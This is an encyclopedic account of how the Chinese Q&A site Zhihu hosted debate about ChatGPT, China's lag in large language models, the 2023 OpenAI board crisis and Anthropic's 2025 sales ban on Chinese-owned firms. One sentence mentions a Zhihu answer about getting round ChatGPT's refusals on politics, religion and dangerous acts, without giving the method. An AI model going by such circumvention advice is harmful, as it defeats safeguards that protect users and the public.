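# Zhihu and the Chinese debate about ChatGPT, AGI and AI laboratories

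## How Zhihu works and how it compares with other Chinese venues

Zhihu (知乎) is a Chinese question-and-answer site that opened in January 2011. Like the American site Quora, it lets anyone with an account post questions, answer them, and vote on what others have written. After the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Zhihu became one of the places where Chinese engineers, researchers, students and curious outsiders argued publicly about artificial intelligence. Much of the argument concerned large language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and its rivals, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Users disagreed about whether Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, could catch up with the leading American ones. They also disagreed about how far off artificial general intelligence was (AGI, meaning AI that can do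 most intellectual work at least as well as people), and whether OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic deserved their reputations.

Zhihu's founders, led by Zhou Yuan, who still runs the company, at first admitted people by referral or after a long application, and they courted experts. The site had more than ten million registered users by the end of 2013, and by the early 2020s management wanted a mass audience. The company listed its shares in New York in 2021 and in Hong Kong in 2022. AI is one of many subjects on Zhihu and is not its main source of revenue. Zhihu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of 1.34 billion yuan, of which 828 million came from paid reading and the licensing of stories, a business centred on short fiction.

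### From a question to the hot list

A Zhihu thread is one question with all its answers and comments. The asker writes a title, picks topic tags and may add a description with links, formulas, figures or code. Other users can then edit all of this until the site locks the question. *Engage Wider Audience or Facilitate Quality Answers?* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reports that this happens once the question has a set number of good answers, once it reaches the hot list of the fifty most popular questions at the moment, or once moderators see little left to improve. Users who follow a question get a notification when someone posts a new answer, so an old thread can become active again years later.

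Readers can upvote an answer, which helps it rise in its thread, but Zhihu's software also affects the order. Zhihu's *2025 Annual Report* describes a ranking algorithm called TopicRank and, on top of it, a "Trustworthy Content Model" that combines AI with users' reactions to sort posts by quality. By mid-2026 the company was also using a large language model to check posts against outside evidence, and was limiting the spread of posts the system rated as poor. Zhihu describes this mixture only in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much an answer's position depends on readers and how much on the company's software.

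Zhihu verifies some writers and gives others the title of "Honored Creator"; the number of Honored Creators grew by 29.4% in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it added two kinds of certification, one for results in professional competitions and scientific research and one for open-source software projects. The second suits AI well, since many of the people who know most about a model are programmers with no academic post. Certification confirms a writer's background, but not the writer's opinions on, for example, a rival laboratory's motives.

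Zhihu questions about new models, papers and scandals usually begin with 如何评价, "How to evaluate". Because these questions call for a verdict, no single answer can settle them, and someone who has trained or tested a similar model can add something a journalist can't. The format also gathers rival verdicts in one place. Specialists have good reason to write within hours of a release, when the question may be on the hot list and an early answer can collect upvotes. How often they do so is harder to establish; Zhihu refers only to "timely" contributions from universities and technology companies. Laboratories sometimes write on the site themselves. According to DoNews' *知乎*, a running list of headlines at the technology outlet, DeepSeek ended a week of software releases in March 2025 with an article exclusive to Zhihu that disclosed a theoretical profit margin of 545%.

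### What draws a crowd

He and colleagues provide the best measurements of how a question's wording affects the answers it receives. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, they searched Zhihu for six phrases such as "research finds" and "research proves", and collected 837 questions with 157,684 answers. They discarded questions that did not ask about a particular piece of research, which left 324 questions and 34,334 answers, the oldest from 2012. Two of the researchers labelled each question for devices such as emotional wording, hedging, or the name of a famous institute. They labelled at least a thousand answers by hand and trained text classifiers to label the rest for traits such as whether they were on topic and supported by evidence. They then used regressions to measure the relationship between the questions' wording and the answers.

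The average question in the sample had about 620,000 views and 109 answers, though a few very large threads raise those averages. About 86% of answers stayed on topic and about half offered evidence. Only 7% engaged with another user's answer, so most threads were closer to collections of separate essays than to debates.

Questions with titles that stirred emotion had 57% more answers and 52% more views. Those with titles that named a prominent institute or scientist had 23% more views and 13% more answers, but a smaller share of those answers gave evidence or reasons, and He and colleagues noticed that some writers attacked the researchers rather than the research. A larger share of answers were properly argued when the asker pointed to the original paper, but 16% fewer people answered when the asker explained the methods in detail. Across the sample, the more answers a question had, the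 smaller the share that cited evidence, although the correlation was weak (-0.23).

These findings may not apply to AI, even to a question that names OpenAI and hints at national humiliation and so has the features that went with large crowds and thin arguments. They are correlations, about two thirds of the questions concerned health or the life sciences, and only four (1.2%) concerned computing. Titles that advertised "the latest" research had 16% fewer answers, contrary to the usual picture of Zhihu as a place that rushes to the newest thing. The finding about sources probably does apply to AI. Askers linked to second-hand material, mostly explanatory articles in Chinese, in 63% of questions. Only 17% of questions had a direct link to the original paper, and another 21% gave just its title. Many people who argue about a foreign paper on Zhihu are therefore likely to have first read about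 it in somebody else's retelling.

### Is it the main venue?

The strongest statements of Zhihu's importance come from the company and from coverage of its own events. In January 2024, DoNews summed up an AI gathering hosted by Zhihu by saying that Zhihu was now the most important platform on the whole internet for announcing AI trends. Zhihu's finance chief, Wang Han, was more careful. In an April 2025 interview reported by Cao in *Zhihu, a Quora-like Q&A platform, bets on AI search*, Wang hoped that the site's AI search tool would make Zhihu the primary Chinese platform for professional knowledge and public discussion, but gave no count of AI posts on Zhihu compared with other platforms. In its annual report for 2025, the company claims only that Zhihu is "an important venue". It also cites a Qbit Research Institute study that ranked Zhihu first among the community platforms that AI assistants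 quote in professional fields, though such quotations are a poor guide to where people argue.

The competition is easier to see side by side.

| Venue | Usual length | How long it stays in view | Who writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhihu | From one line to a long essay | Answers stay under their question, and new ones can join for years | Specialists, students and lay users in the same thread |
| WeChat public accounts | Long articles | Articles keep their own address, but most readers arrive in the first days through subscriptions and shared links | Media outlets, companies, laboratories, individual bloggers |
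| Weibo | Short posts | Hours or days, until the next trending topic | Celebrities, media, company staff, the general public |
| Xiaohongshu | Pictures or video with a short text | As long as the recommendation feed favours a post | Mostly individuals writing from experience |
| Developer communities such as CSDN | Tutorials, code, error reports | Years, through search | Programmers |

WeChat is Zhihu's main rival for long writing. A laboratory or well-known researcher with a WeChat account controls the page and can choose which comments appear under an article, whereas on Zhihu a critic's answer may appear above the laboratory's own. A DeepSeek researcher's viral post, discussed below, appeared on WeChat. Weibo is faster and louder, and developer communities are better for finding out whether a model runs on a given graphics card. On Zhihu, disagreement stays attached to the question that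 provoked it. This makes an argument unusually easy to follow years later, which may be part of why outsiders rate the site so highly. Foreign platforms are hardly an alternative, because mainland users cannot reach X or Reddit without getting round the state's blocks. LinkedIn closed its Chinese service in 2023.

Zhihu's size does not support the stronger claim either. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) put average monthly users at 105.3 million in 2023 and 83.0 million in 2024. The count covers devices that open the app and people who log in on the web, so it misses anyone who reads a thread in a browser without an account. The Bamboo Works' *Zhihu's loss narrows sharply on improving margins* gave 81.1 million for the third quarter of 2024, down 26.6% from a year earlier, and Wang still cited "over 81 million" in April 2025.

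Zhihu described its monthly users as "stable" in 2025 and again in the first half of 2026 without giving a number, and 方块三 (2026) noted in *牵手DeepSeek，知乎想通了* that the company had long since stopped publishing one. Its reported share of active users under 30 fell from 73.2% at the end of 2025 to 51.5% six months later, while the share of women fell from 59.6% to 46.8%. With a stable user base, a change in how the company measures its users seems more likely than a change in who uses the site.

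Wang said the audience was smaller because Zhihu had cut its spending on recruiting users by more than 80% and was no longer pursuing volume. *DeepSeek能拯救知乎吗？* ("Can DeepSeek save Zhihu?", 2026), an opinion piece from 人人都是产品经理, gives a less flattering explanation. It argues that short video took people's leisure time, Xiaohongshu took their questions about everyday life, and chatbots then took the questions that had been Zhihu's speciality. Both explanations may be true, but without a current user figure, nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. Zhihu is clearly one of the main places for long public argument about AI in Chinese, but there isn't enough evidence to call it the main one.

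### Who is missing from the threads

The state limits what Zhihu can publish. In March 2018 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, had app stores remove Zhihu for seven days over illegal content and lax supervision. In December 2021 the regulator's Beijing office told the company to correct practices that had allowed unlawful information to be published. Zhihu moderates with that history in mind, as any Chinese platform must. Later readers cannot tell how many answers were removed, so if a thread contains no criticism of, for example, Chinese AI regulation, that is weak evidence that nobody objected to it.

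Zhihu also withdrew anonymous posting in July 2023. Nearly a third of the askers in the sample that He and colleagues studied had been anonymous. In discussions of AI, the change matters most for laboratory employees, who know the most about their laboratories and have the most to lose if identified. DoNews reported in November 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had dismissed a researcher over paid outside interviews that it treated as leaks of trade secrets, and had warned other staff against giving them. The people who do write are self-selected, with time, an opinion, and either no employer who objects or one who welcomes the publicity.

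By 2026 there was also doubt about whether a person had written an answer at all. The piece in 人人都是产品经理 described answer after answer on Zhihu in the same recognisable AI phrasing, thousands of characters long with nothing new in them. It warned that hundreds of machine-written replies could bury an answer that had taken a professional three hours to write. It also criticised training firms that had used Zhihu's name to sell poor courses, some with false advertising. The flood of AI answers is one writer's impression, with no count behind it, but the mechanism is plausible because a site that rewards long, confident, well-organised text is an easy target for software that produces it.

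Zhihu had given a partial reply in its half-year results three months earlier. It said that it supported responsible use of AI in writing, had improved the labelling and detection of machine-written posts, and had reinforced writers' responsibility for what they publish. It did not say how many posts it had labelled or removed. On the August results call (*ZH Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026), Zhou said that the daily volume of new high-quality content had grown by more than 16% in a year, though Zhihu's own system decides what counts as high quality. Zhou also described a newer business that helps brands build up professional content that AI systems will understand and cite. Its number of clients had risen by half in a quarter. Technology is one of the industries Zhihu's marketing business focuses on, so readers have some reason to be wary of a polished answer about a technology company's product.

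### The company as selector

Zhihu now has a financial stake in DeepSeek, one of the laboratories its users argue about. In September 2026 it committed 1.5 billion yuan to an investment fund, and in November it confirmed that the fund had indirectly bought a low single-digit percentage of DeepSeek. 字母榜's *DeepSeek成了知乎的答案* (2026) cites an estimate by the business outlet 36Kr that Zhihu's own share is about 0.25%. The 1.5 billion yuan exceeded Zhihu's market value in Hong Kong just before the announcement. 凤凰网科技's *知乎与DeepSeek达成内容合作，AI回答将标注来源* (2026) reported that four days later the two companies agreed that DeepSeek's chatbot would search Zhihu's threads and show the source and author of what it used. This does not prove that Zhihu favours DeepSeek in its rankings, but it gives the company a motive to do so that it lacked when most of the threads in this account were new.

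The motive matters most for Zhihu Frontier, the company's English-language account and newsletter, which selects and translates answers about AI. Foreign readers who do not know Chinese often encounter the site this way. The answers they see are selected twice, first by the upvotes and software that raised them in their threads, then by a company that wants to look like the home of Chinese AI expertise. Dull, crude or politically awkward answers are unlikely to get through both stages. Of the twelve weekly issues from January to April 2026, five name DeepSeek in the title and three name Anthropic or its model Claude. Those issues came out before Zhihu put money into the fund, so the investment cannot explain the emphasis on DeepSeek, which was in any case the obvious Chinese story of the season.

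## ChatGPT and the question of why China had not built it, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without opening registration to people in mainland China, but many tried it anyway. Jiang reported in *OpenAI's latest chatbot is sending Chinese users into a frenzy* that within a week people were reaching it through virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers, and posting screenshots of the emails, haikus and code it wrote. Shops on the e-commerce site Taobao sold ready-made accounts until early February 2023, when users noticed that Taobao had blocked the sales, according to What's on Weibo's *ChatGPT in China*.

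According to an unsigned Chinese essay that the portal Wenxuecity (2023) reposted in February, most Chinese bloggers writing about ChatGPT in early December 2022 were translating Twitter posts, while scholars on Zhihu had begun asking what had gone wrong in China. Interest outside technical circles dropped after a week, then returned much more strongly after the Spring Festival, when Microsoft and Google began competing in public. Liu Yanqiu gave the same dates in *ChatGPT能让TMT投资“借尸还魂”吗?* ("Can ChatGPT bring tech investment back from the dead?") and admitted to having expected ChatGPT to fade like the metaverse. If the essay is right about Zhihu, the discussion there of why China had not built ChatGPT began about two months before most of the country took an interest in the product.

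### The first answers

Three highly upvoted answers to the Zhihu question on how to evaluate ChatGPT survive in an English digest, DataFunSummit's *How to Evaluate OpenAI's Super Conversational Model ChatGPT?*. The digest gives no vote counts, and it paraphrases the answers, so it can be used for their substance but not their wording. In the one about China, the computer-vision researcher Cao Yue wrote that many researchers who had begun studying language before GPT-3 were still stuck in the era of BERT, and that researchers in China could hardly get access to GPT-3.

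BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, learns by filling in words hidden from a sentence. Researchers then train it further on labelled examples of one task, such as sorting reviews into good and bad, so each task ends up with its own model. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, learns only to predict the next word, but it is large enough to pick up a task from a few examples typed into the prompt, with no further training. Researchers call this in-context learning. Cao admitted having misunderstood it at first, and had come to see it as an ability that emerges when models of this kind become large.

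Staying with BERT was a reasonable choice at the time. Zhang Qi, Gui Tao and colleagues (2023) point out in their textbook *大规模语言模型* ("Large-scale language models") that GPT-3 did not outperform models trained for a single task, and that the prompting methods that followed mostly failed to beat fine-tuned models by a clear margin. A researcher who needed a good benchmark score for a paper had little reason to switch. Trying GPT-3 might have persuaded some researchers, but OpenAI excluded China when it opened its API to the public in November 2021.

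The other ingredient was reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to OpenAI, trainers ranked alternative replies to the same message from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI then adjusted the chatbot so that its replies earned higher predicted scores, repeating the process several times. A Zhihu user called Trinkle, who said they had helped train ChatGPT, advised others to make this stage more efficient, write better software for it, and pay attention to the quality and variety of their data. The third answer, by Gh0u1L5, was about getting round ChatGPT's refusals on politics, religion and dangerous acts. People in the thread were interested in more than national failure, but Cao's answer is the one that bears on the later argument.

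### Zhang Junlin's two paradigm shifts

Zhang Junlin, who led research and development on new technology at Weibo, built a long Zhihu essay around a point like Cao's. A condensed English version, *Paradigm Shifts in Large Language Model Research and Future Directions*, is reliable on the argument but less so on the details. For instance, it gives the training data for DeepMind's model Chinchilla as 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), when the real figure was 1.4 trillion.

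Zhang argued that Chinese teams had fallen behind mainly because they understood the purpose of language models differently, and less because they lacked computing power. The essay describes two shifts in the field's recent history. Before the first, researchers broke language into intermediate problems, such as labelling parts of speech or parsing sentences, and built systems for each. BERT and the early GPT models learned most of this from large amounts of text, which made separate work on those problems largely unnecessary. Chinese researchers adopted this approach promptly and kept pace for a couple of years.

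The second shift began with GPT-3. Developers now aimed to build a single general model that would carry out tasks on request, and to improve it by increasing its size and the data and computing power used to train it. Zhang judged that OpenAI had since stayed about six months ahead of Google and two years ahead of Chinese teams.

The essay's survey of what happens as models grow offers part of an explanation for why so many competent people missed the second shift. Scores on tests of knowledge rise smoothly with size, but some other abilities hardly appear until a model passes a certain size. On some tasks, performance falls from small to mid-sized models and then recovers in large ones. A team that tried such tasks on a mid-sized model would have seen little reason to pay for a much bigger one. This also blurs Zhang's distinction between understanding and computing power, because a laboratory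 that can't afford large models has trouble learning what they can do.

To reproduce ChatGPT, Zhang recommended training a GPT-style model on text and plenty of computer code, since models trained on code seemed to reason better, and then tuning it on requests from real users. To reduce the computing required, the model could look facts up in an outside store and so need fewer parameters, or it could use a sparse design, as DeepSeek's best-known models later did, in which only part of the network works on each word. Zhang also wanted researchers to find the limits of scaling, work on complex reasoning and write harder tests based on what users ask.

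The two-year estimate fits the one case that is easy to date. Tang Jie of Tsinghua University dates the university's GLM-130B to August 2022 in the slides *GLM*. *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT* (Matsakis, 2023) notes that GLM-130B outperformed GPT-3, which was two years old by then.

Zhang wrote after ChatGPT had made the case obvious, but a few people had made it earlier. On 20 November 2022, ten days before ChatGPT came out, Fu, Khot and Peng (2022) finished the English version of an essay on the abilities of large models. They described a possible shift from fine-tuning small models to prompting large ones. Even they thought researchers needed very clear reasons to adopt models that were expensive, awkward to use and perhaps only mediocre in performance.

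### Li Bojie's two superstitions

In his December 2022 piece, *What is hindering domestic teams from researching products like ChatGPT?*, Li Bojie blamed the way Chinese companies were run. Li was the first recruit in Huawei's "Genius Youth" scheme, with a salary of about 3 million yuan a year. According to Wang Yakun's *Sending Signals to Aliens, Unwilling to Be Flattened by Life* (2024), he left after ChatGPT's release to pursue his own venture. The copy of the piece on Li's website doesn't mention Zhihu, so although the title resembles a Zhihu question, it is safer to treat the piece as part of the wider Chinese debate.

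Li first pointed to market size. Chinese technology companies sell mostly at home, while American companies have larger markets. Because a product costs about the same to develop however many customers it has, the American companies can pay better salaries and support research that earns nothing for years. He thought breakthroughs like ChatGPT rarely came from product departments working to tight schedules.

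His second cause was "architectural superstition", the habit of treating a paper from Google or Microsoft as scripture while ignoring the same idea when a colleague proposes it. Managers with this habit prefer to patch existing designs. When offered a new one, they ask which customer can use it, how much money it will make, and why nobody else has done it. "Ecological superstition" is the related belief that other people's technical standards are the only ones possible and that everything must be compatible with them. Li added that some companies made the opposite mistake, building closed systems and promoting them with subsidies or administrative orders. He attributed both superstitions partly to China being a latecomer and partly to a culture with little taste for adventure.

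Li admitted that ChatGPT would have passed the managers' three questions fairly easily, because it is simple to turn into a product. His example of a project that might never have won approval was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. His argument therefore applies better to the years of unprofitable research before ChatGPT than to ChatGPT itself. It rests on one insider's experience, which is useful but is little evidence of how common the habit was.

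Li was nevertheless an optimist. When he published his first paper at SIGCOMM, the leading conference on computer networks, six years earlier, Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing was almost the only institution in China that could get papers accepted there. By 2022 Chinese companies and universities had several accepted every year. Li expected AI to follow the same path, and wrote that a Chinese OpenAI and a Chinese DeepMind were already coming. The comparison is some evidence that China could catch up in an established field, but weaker evidence that Chinese companies would start choosing new directions, which Li had complained they did not do.

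### Chips, data, censorship and people

Press interviews and Weibo posts from the same months added causes that Cao, Zhang and Li had played down or left out. Some of these causes better explain why China might be slow to catch up than why it was behind.

US export restrictions on advanced chips can't explain why no Chinese laboratory had trained a model comparable to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, by early 2022. OpenAI finished training GPT-3.5 around then, and the restrictions began only that October. Zheng Weimin, a professor at Tsinghua, said in South China Morning Post's *China's ChatGPT ambitions must overcome US trade restrictions on advanced AI chips* that a Chinese ChatGPT would need tens of thousands of Nvidia's A100 chips. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Matsakis interviewed, did not expect the restrictions to put China at a serious disadvantage in the next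 few years. Zhou Ming, who founded the Beijing start-up Langboat, accepted that the shortage was real, but told Qian (2023), in *Lack of High-End GPUs Stymies Chinese ChatGPT-Like Bot Developers*, that understanding large models better was more important, which is close to Zhang's position.

The popular argument that Chinese laboratories lacked training data was partly wrong. In a widely shared article that Irene Zhang (2023) translated in *China's ChatGPT Fever*, Xiao Fang, a reporter at the business outlet Jiemian, cited a count in which English accounted for 60.4% of content on the world's top ten million websites and Chinese for 1.4%. Xiao blamed Chinese platforms for locking their content away and judging it by how much time users spent on it. The essay on Wenxuecity made the same complaint about Chinese text but observed that ChatGPT already conversed in Chinese better than models built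 for the language. Evidently a model can learn much of what it needs from English and use it in Chinese, and Chinese laboratories could download English text too. ChatGPT's performance in Chinese also counts against the claim, which What's on Weibo attributes to a business-school professor, that Chinese is harder for a model to learn.

Censorship came up often on Weibo. One commenter thought it useless to compete with ChatGPT "in a place that has sensitive words everywhere". Outside China, Rui Ma of the consultancy Tech Buzz China told Matsakis that Chinese companies could not just put a product out and see what happened, and expected the first public versions to be more limited. Censorship is a good explanation for why a company would be reluctant to release a chatbot, but a poorer one for why no Chinese laboratory had trained an equally good model in private. The known versions of Zhang's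 and Li's pieces do not mention censorship, perhaps because engineers thought it secondary or unwise to raise.

The argument about people concerned both their numbers and what researchers were rewarded for. AMiner (2023), a Chinese service that tracks researchers, counted only 87 people on the ChatGPT team, with an average age of 32, among them three Tsinghua graduates. Matsakis cites an estimate that about 30% of leading AI researchers come from China and that most of them go on to live and work in the United States. An undated note from Peking University's mathematics school says that the main shortage is of people who have mastered both algorithms and engineering, and that Chinese researchers were stronger in computer vision than in language or reinforcement learning, the two fields that ChatGPT combined. The writer on Wenxuecity also blamed closed borders during the pandemic, because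 for three years researchers could not travel to conferences and learn what isn't published in papers.

In ChinaTalk's *ChatGPT*, a set of translated interviews from December 2022, the Tsinghua computer scientist Huang Minlie said that InstructGPT, ChatGPT's close predecessor, looked unimpressive on academic benchmarks and might even count as a step backwards. But it was good at what real users asked for, which the benchmarks did not measure. Researchers competing for benchmark scores would have had trouble noticing how good it was.

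### Could China catch up?

In February 2023 the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily (2023) found Chinese opinion divided between people who saw ChatGPT as a leap that put domestic technology to shame and people who thought Chinese companies already had the underlying techniques. Zhang Cheng, who teaches information management at Fudan University, made the best argument for the second view, telling the newspaper that OpenAI had published the InstructGPT paper in March 2022, with a diagram almost identical to the one on ChatGPT's web page, and that every component had a long history. Li Di, chief executive of the chatbot company Xiaoice, told Chinese reporters that OpenAI's advantage came from concentrating on language models for years, and that others could build up the same experience. Sheehan also expected a Chinese equivalent fairly soon, though perhaps not quite as good.

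Pessimists replied that the causes went deeper than one product. In Xiao Fang's account, technology companies were so busy competing in each other's markets for short video, taxis and consumer loans that even those that wanted to do research could not risk the distraction. Zhao Hejuan, in *Beware of the Widening Gap in the AI Field*, told Chinese companies that only the next innovation mattered, whatever they had achieved before. On this view, a Chinese ChatGPT would prove little, because OpenAI would have moved on by then.

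The two sides disagreed about what had made ChatGPT hard to build. If the hard part was knowing that a very large model trained with human feedback would be worth the money, OpenAI had just shown everyone that it was, and Chinese teams could expect to close much of the gap in months. If the hard part was having the engineering skill, computing power and patience to fund uncertain research, a public demonstration would help much less.

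Chinese AI projects did at least attract money and attention quickly. An April 2023 press report on Wenxuecity said that Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, met the chatbot team every night before the test release, and that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, was reading AI papers and sharing notes on them. Wang Huiwen, a former executive of the delivery company Meituan, had gathered investment commitments of more than $300 million for a new AI company by February, according to Liu Yanqiu. Geopolitechs' *Five Real Problems of China's Large Language Model Industry* (2024) counted more than 130 large language models released by Chinese companies in 2023. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, two weeks after national rules for such services took effect, which proved wrong the Weibo users who had said that censorship made a Chinese ChatGPT impossible.

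Chinese models were slower to match ChatGPT in quality. In May 2023 Qiu Xipeng, who led Fudan University's MOSS model, told Liu Xiaojie (2023), in *China-Made LLMs Lag Far Behind ChatGPT, Industry Sources Say*, that they were similar to ChatGPT for chatting but not as tools for work, and would need months to reach its level. A month later Lin (2023), in *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days*, described Chinese models as products of launch events, not yet fit for commercial use. Benchmark scores were again misleading, this time because they made the imitators look better than they were. Qiu, with Yan Hang, Gao Yang and colleagues (2023), warned that models said to reproduce ChatGPT's performance matched it on some tests but trailed it in knowledge and reasoning.

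Zhao's warning about a moving target also proved correct. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the same month that Tang's group at Tsinghua released its first chatbot, ChatGLM. In slides with a timeline running to January 2024, Tang wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had revealed a generation gap. In a Tsinghua industry survey that January, Zhu Yashu and Liu Bibo (2024) claimed that China had quickly followed and reached a leading position with its own technology. Tang's assessment is more believable because he was building the models and had good reason to present them well. A Microsoft executive had told journalists in February 2023 that the United States was only months ahead, but at the end of that year no Chinese model was generally as good as GPT-4, which was by then nine months old.

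The results fit a mixed answer. Once OpenAI had shown that the method worked, dozens of Chinese teams could build a passable chatbot within a year, so Zhang was probably right that much of the original gap was due to a lack of understanding. But a gap remained in 2023, even though everyone now understood. It was unclear how much of it was due to chips, since Chinese companies were still using hardware bought before the controls or designed to comply with them, and Washington tightened the rules only in October. No Chinese laboratory had yet produced a method that the leading American ones felt they had to study, which is why DeepSeek's 2025 releases reopened the argument.

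## From the OpenAI board crisis to distrust of Anthropic, 2023 to 2026

On 17 November 2023, while Chinese teams were still trying to match GPT-4, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. Its announcement, reproduced in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his place as chairman of the board and resigned. Three days later, AleksandarK reported in *OpenAI Names Emmett Shear as CEO, Sam Altman Joins Microsoft* that Shear had replaced Murati and Altman was joining Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. More than 730 employees threatened to resign unless the board brought Altman back, and on 22 November OpenAI announced his return.

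### Li Bojie's explanation

Li Bojie, the former Huawei engineer who had blamed managers' "superstitions" for China's failure to build ChatGPT, explained the crisis on Zhihu on 19 November, before anyone knew how it would end. In *The Story of Sam Altman and OpenAI* (2023), he described a struggle in which Altman wanted products and revenue, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever cared more about AGI and safety, and Microsoft wanted more control. Li was repeating what he had heard, and he introduced some of it with "It is said". The article gives one engineer's view and doesn't show what most Zhihu users thought, but its claims are specific enough to check.

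Li thought the two sides were competing for scarce computing power, which Altman's side wanted for ChatGPT and the GPT Store, a planned marketplace for customised chatbots, and Sutskever's side wanted for GPT-5, agents and safety research. Computing power was in fact scarce. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a safety team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough.

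But computing power doesn't seem to be why the board dismissed Altman. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board and, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to remove Altman, said in May 2024 that he had withheld information from the board and misled it. Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. The GPT Store, which OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023 and which Li called the spark, therefore at most added to a conflict that was already well established.

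Li could have got closer to this at the time. He noticed that the board had accused Altman of dishonesty, but treated this as unkind wording in a press release. That same weekend, a journalist quoted in *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time* reported that some directors felt they could not oversee the company because they could not believe what Altman told them.

Li was partly right about Microsoft. He wrote that it wanted to package OpenAI's models into its own products, and that OpenAI's planned marketplace would have weakened Microsoft's position. The two companies did come to compete, and Microsoft listed OpenAI as a competitor in its 2024 annual report. A later Chinese account, 无限研究所's *十年仇怨与一生的死敌* (2026), supports the point about control. It reports that Microsoft's investment came with a veto, which undermined OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any rival that was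 close to AGI. But Microsoft did not organise Altman's dismissal. It learned of the decision only shortly before the public did, and then offered him a job.

Li read the crisis as a typical quarrel between start-up founders, and compared it with the course-review site that he and his girlfriend at the time had set up at university. He was right that Altman was a founder without enough votes to protect himself, since four of the six directors were able to remove him. But Li's lesson, that outside investors with no emotional attachment to a company will harm it for short-term gain, did not fit OpenAI. Its board belonged to a nonprofit and included no investors, and the investors wanted Altman back. Sutskever's three allies were independent directors: Toner, who worked at a university research centre, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora.

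He also wrote that Sutskever had dismissed Brockman. Coinlive's *The whole story of OpenAI's coup* says instead that the board removed Brockman as a director but kept him as president because the company needed him, and that Brockman then chose to resign.

Li doubted that Altman and Sutskever could work together again, and he was right. Sutskever lost his board seat on Altman's return and left OpenAI in May 2024. Li's fear that OpenAI would have no technical leader without Sutskever looks mistaken, given the models it has released since. Nobody can know whether he was right that OpenAI would have become more cautious and less profitable without Altman.

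### Was safety a real motive?

Li believed Sutskever's concern for safety was sincere and thought OpenAI without Altman might become "a beacon for human civilization". The WilmerHale summary seems to rule out a safety motive, but its wording leaves room for one, and OpenAI never released the full report. Toner said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Directors who worried about safety could have dismissed him for that even if they thought no current product was dangerous.

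Another dispute concerned effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into the risks of AI. Toner and McCauley both had links to the movement. A commenter on *OpenAI facts from a weekend*, citing the Wall Street Journal, pointed out that about two days before the dismissal, Sutskever had seen OpenAI executives write that the company needed to cut its ties with effective altruism. The commenter suspected that this turned Sutskever against Altman. It may explain the timing of the dismissal, but it does not explain the decision well, because Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for a year.

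On Weibo, people mostly treated the crisis as entertainment. Global Times' *Chinese netizens let their imaginations run wild as Sam Altman returns* (2023) quotes users who joked that Netflix could not have written it and who imagined a David Fincher film. In one post, a time traveller arranged Altman's dismissal to give humanity time to fight back against AI. Gloomier users wrote that a few people had tried to slow AI down but were powerless against capitalists. Like Li, these users saw a conflict between safety and money, which was more dramatic than a board losing trust in its chief executive.

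The academics Global Times interviewed were less dramatic. Li Zonghui, of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, thought the two sides did not disagree much, since safety research also needs a lot of money. Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University said China had avoided a similar controversy because the government had regulated AI quickly, while companies were still exploring what it could do. But Chinese AI companies were also ordinary businesses, with no nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive for reasons other than profit.

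### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

According to 无限研究所, Dario Amodei turned down an offer during the crisis to become OpenAI's chief executive and merge it with Anthropic, which he and other former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. Amodei had worked on AI at Baidu, where he saw early signs that models improve predictably as they grow. By 2025 he was better known in China for wanting to restrict its access to American technology. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that he had pressed for such restrictions especially after DeepSeek's success that year.

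Anthropic had never offered its model Claude in mainland China, but Chinese companies could use it through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, published on 4 September 2025, ended this access. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, the new rule excluded any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services.

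Anthropic argued that Chinese law could compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operated and whatever their staff wanted. It also said they might use Claude to build tools for China's military or to train weaker models on its outputs, a method called distillation. An Anthropic executive expected the rule to cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

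Outside Zhihu, Chinese reactions to the ban varied. The telecommunications analyst Xiang Ligang told 李萌 (2025), a reporter at Global Times, that the ban was commercial hype from a company exaggerating its own importance. A blogger on NetEase agreed that Anthropic was unfriendly to China, but considered Claude unmatched for programming and wrote that many Chinese projects were using it openly or secretly.

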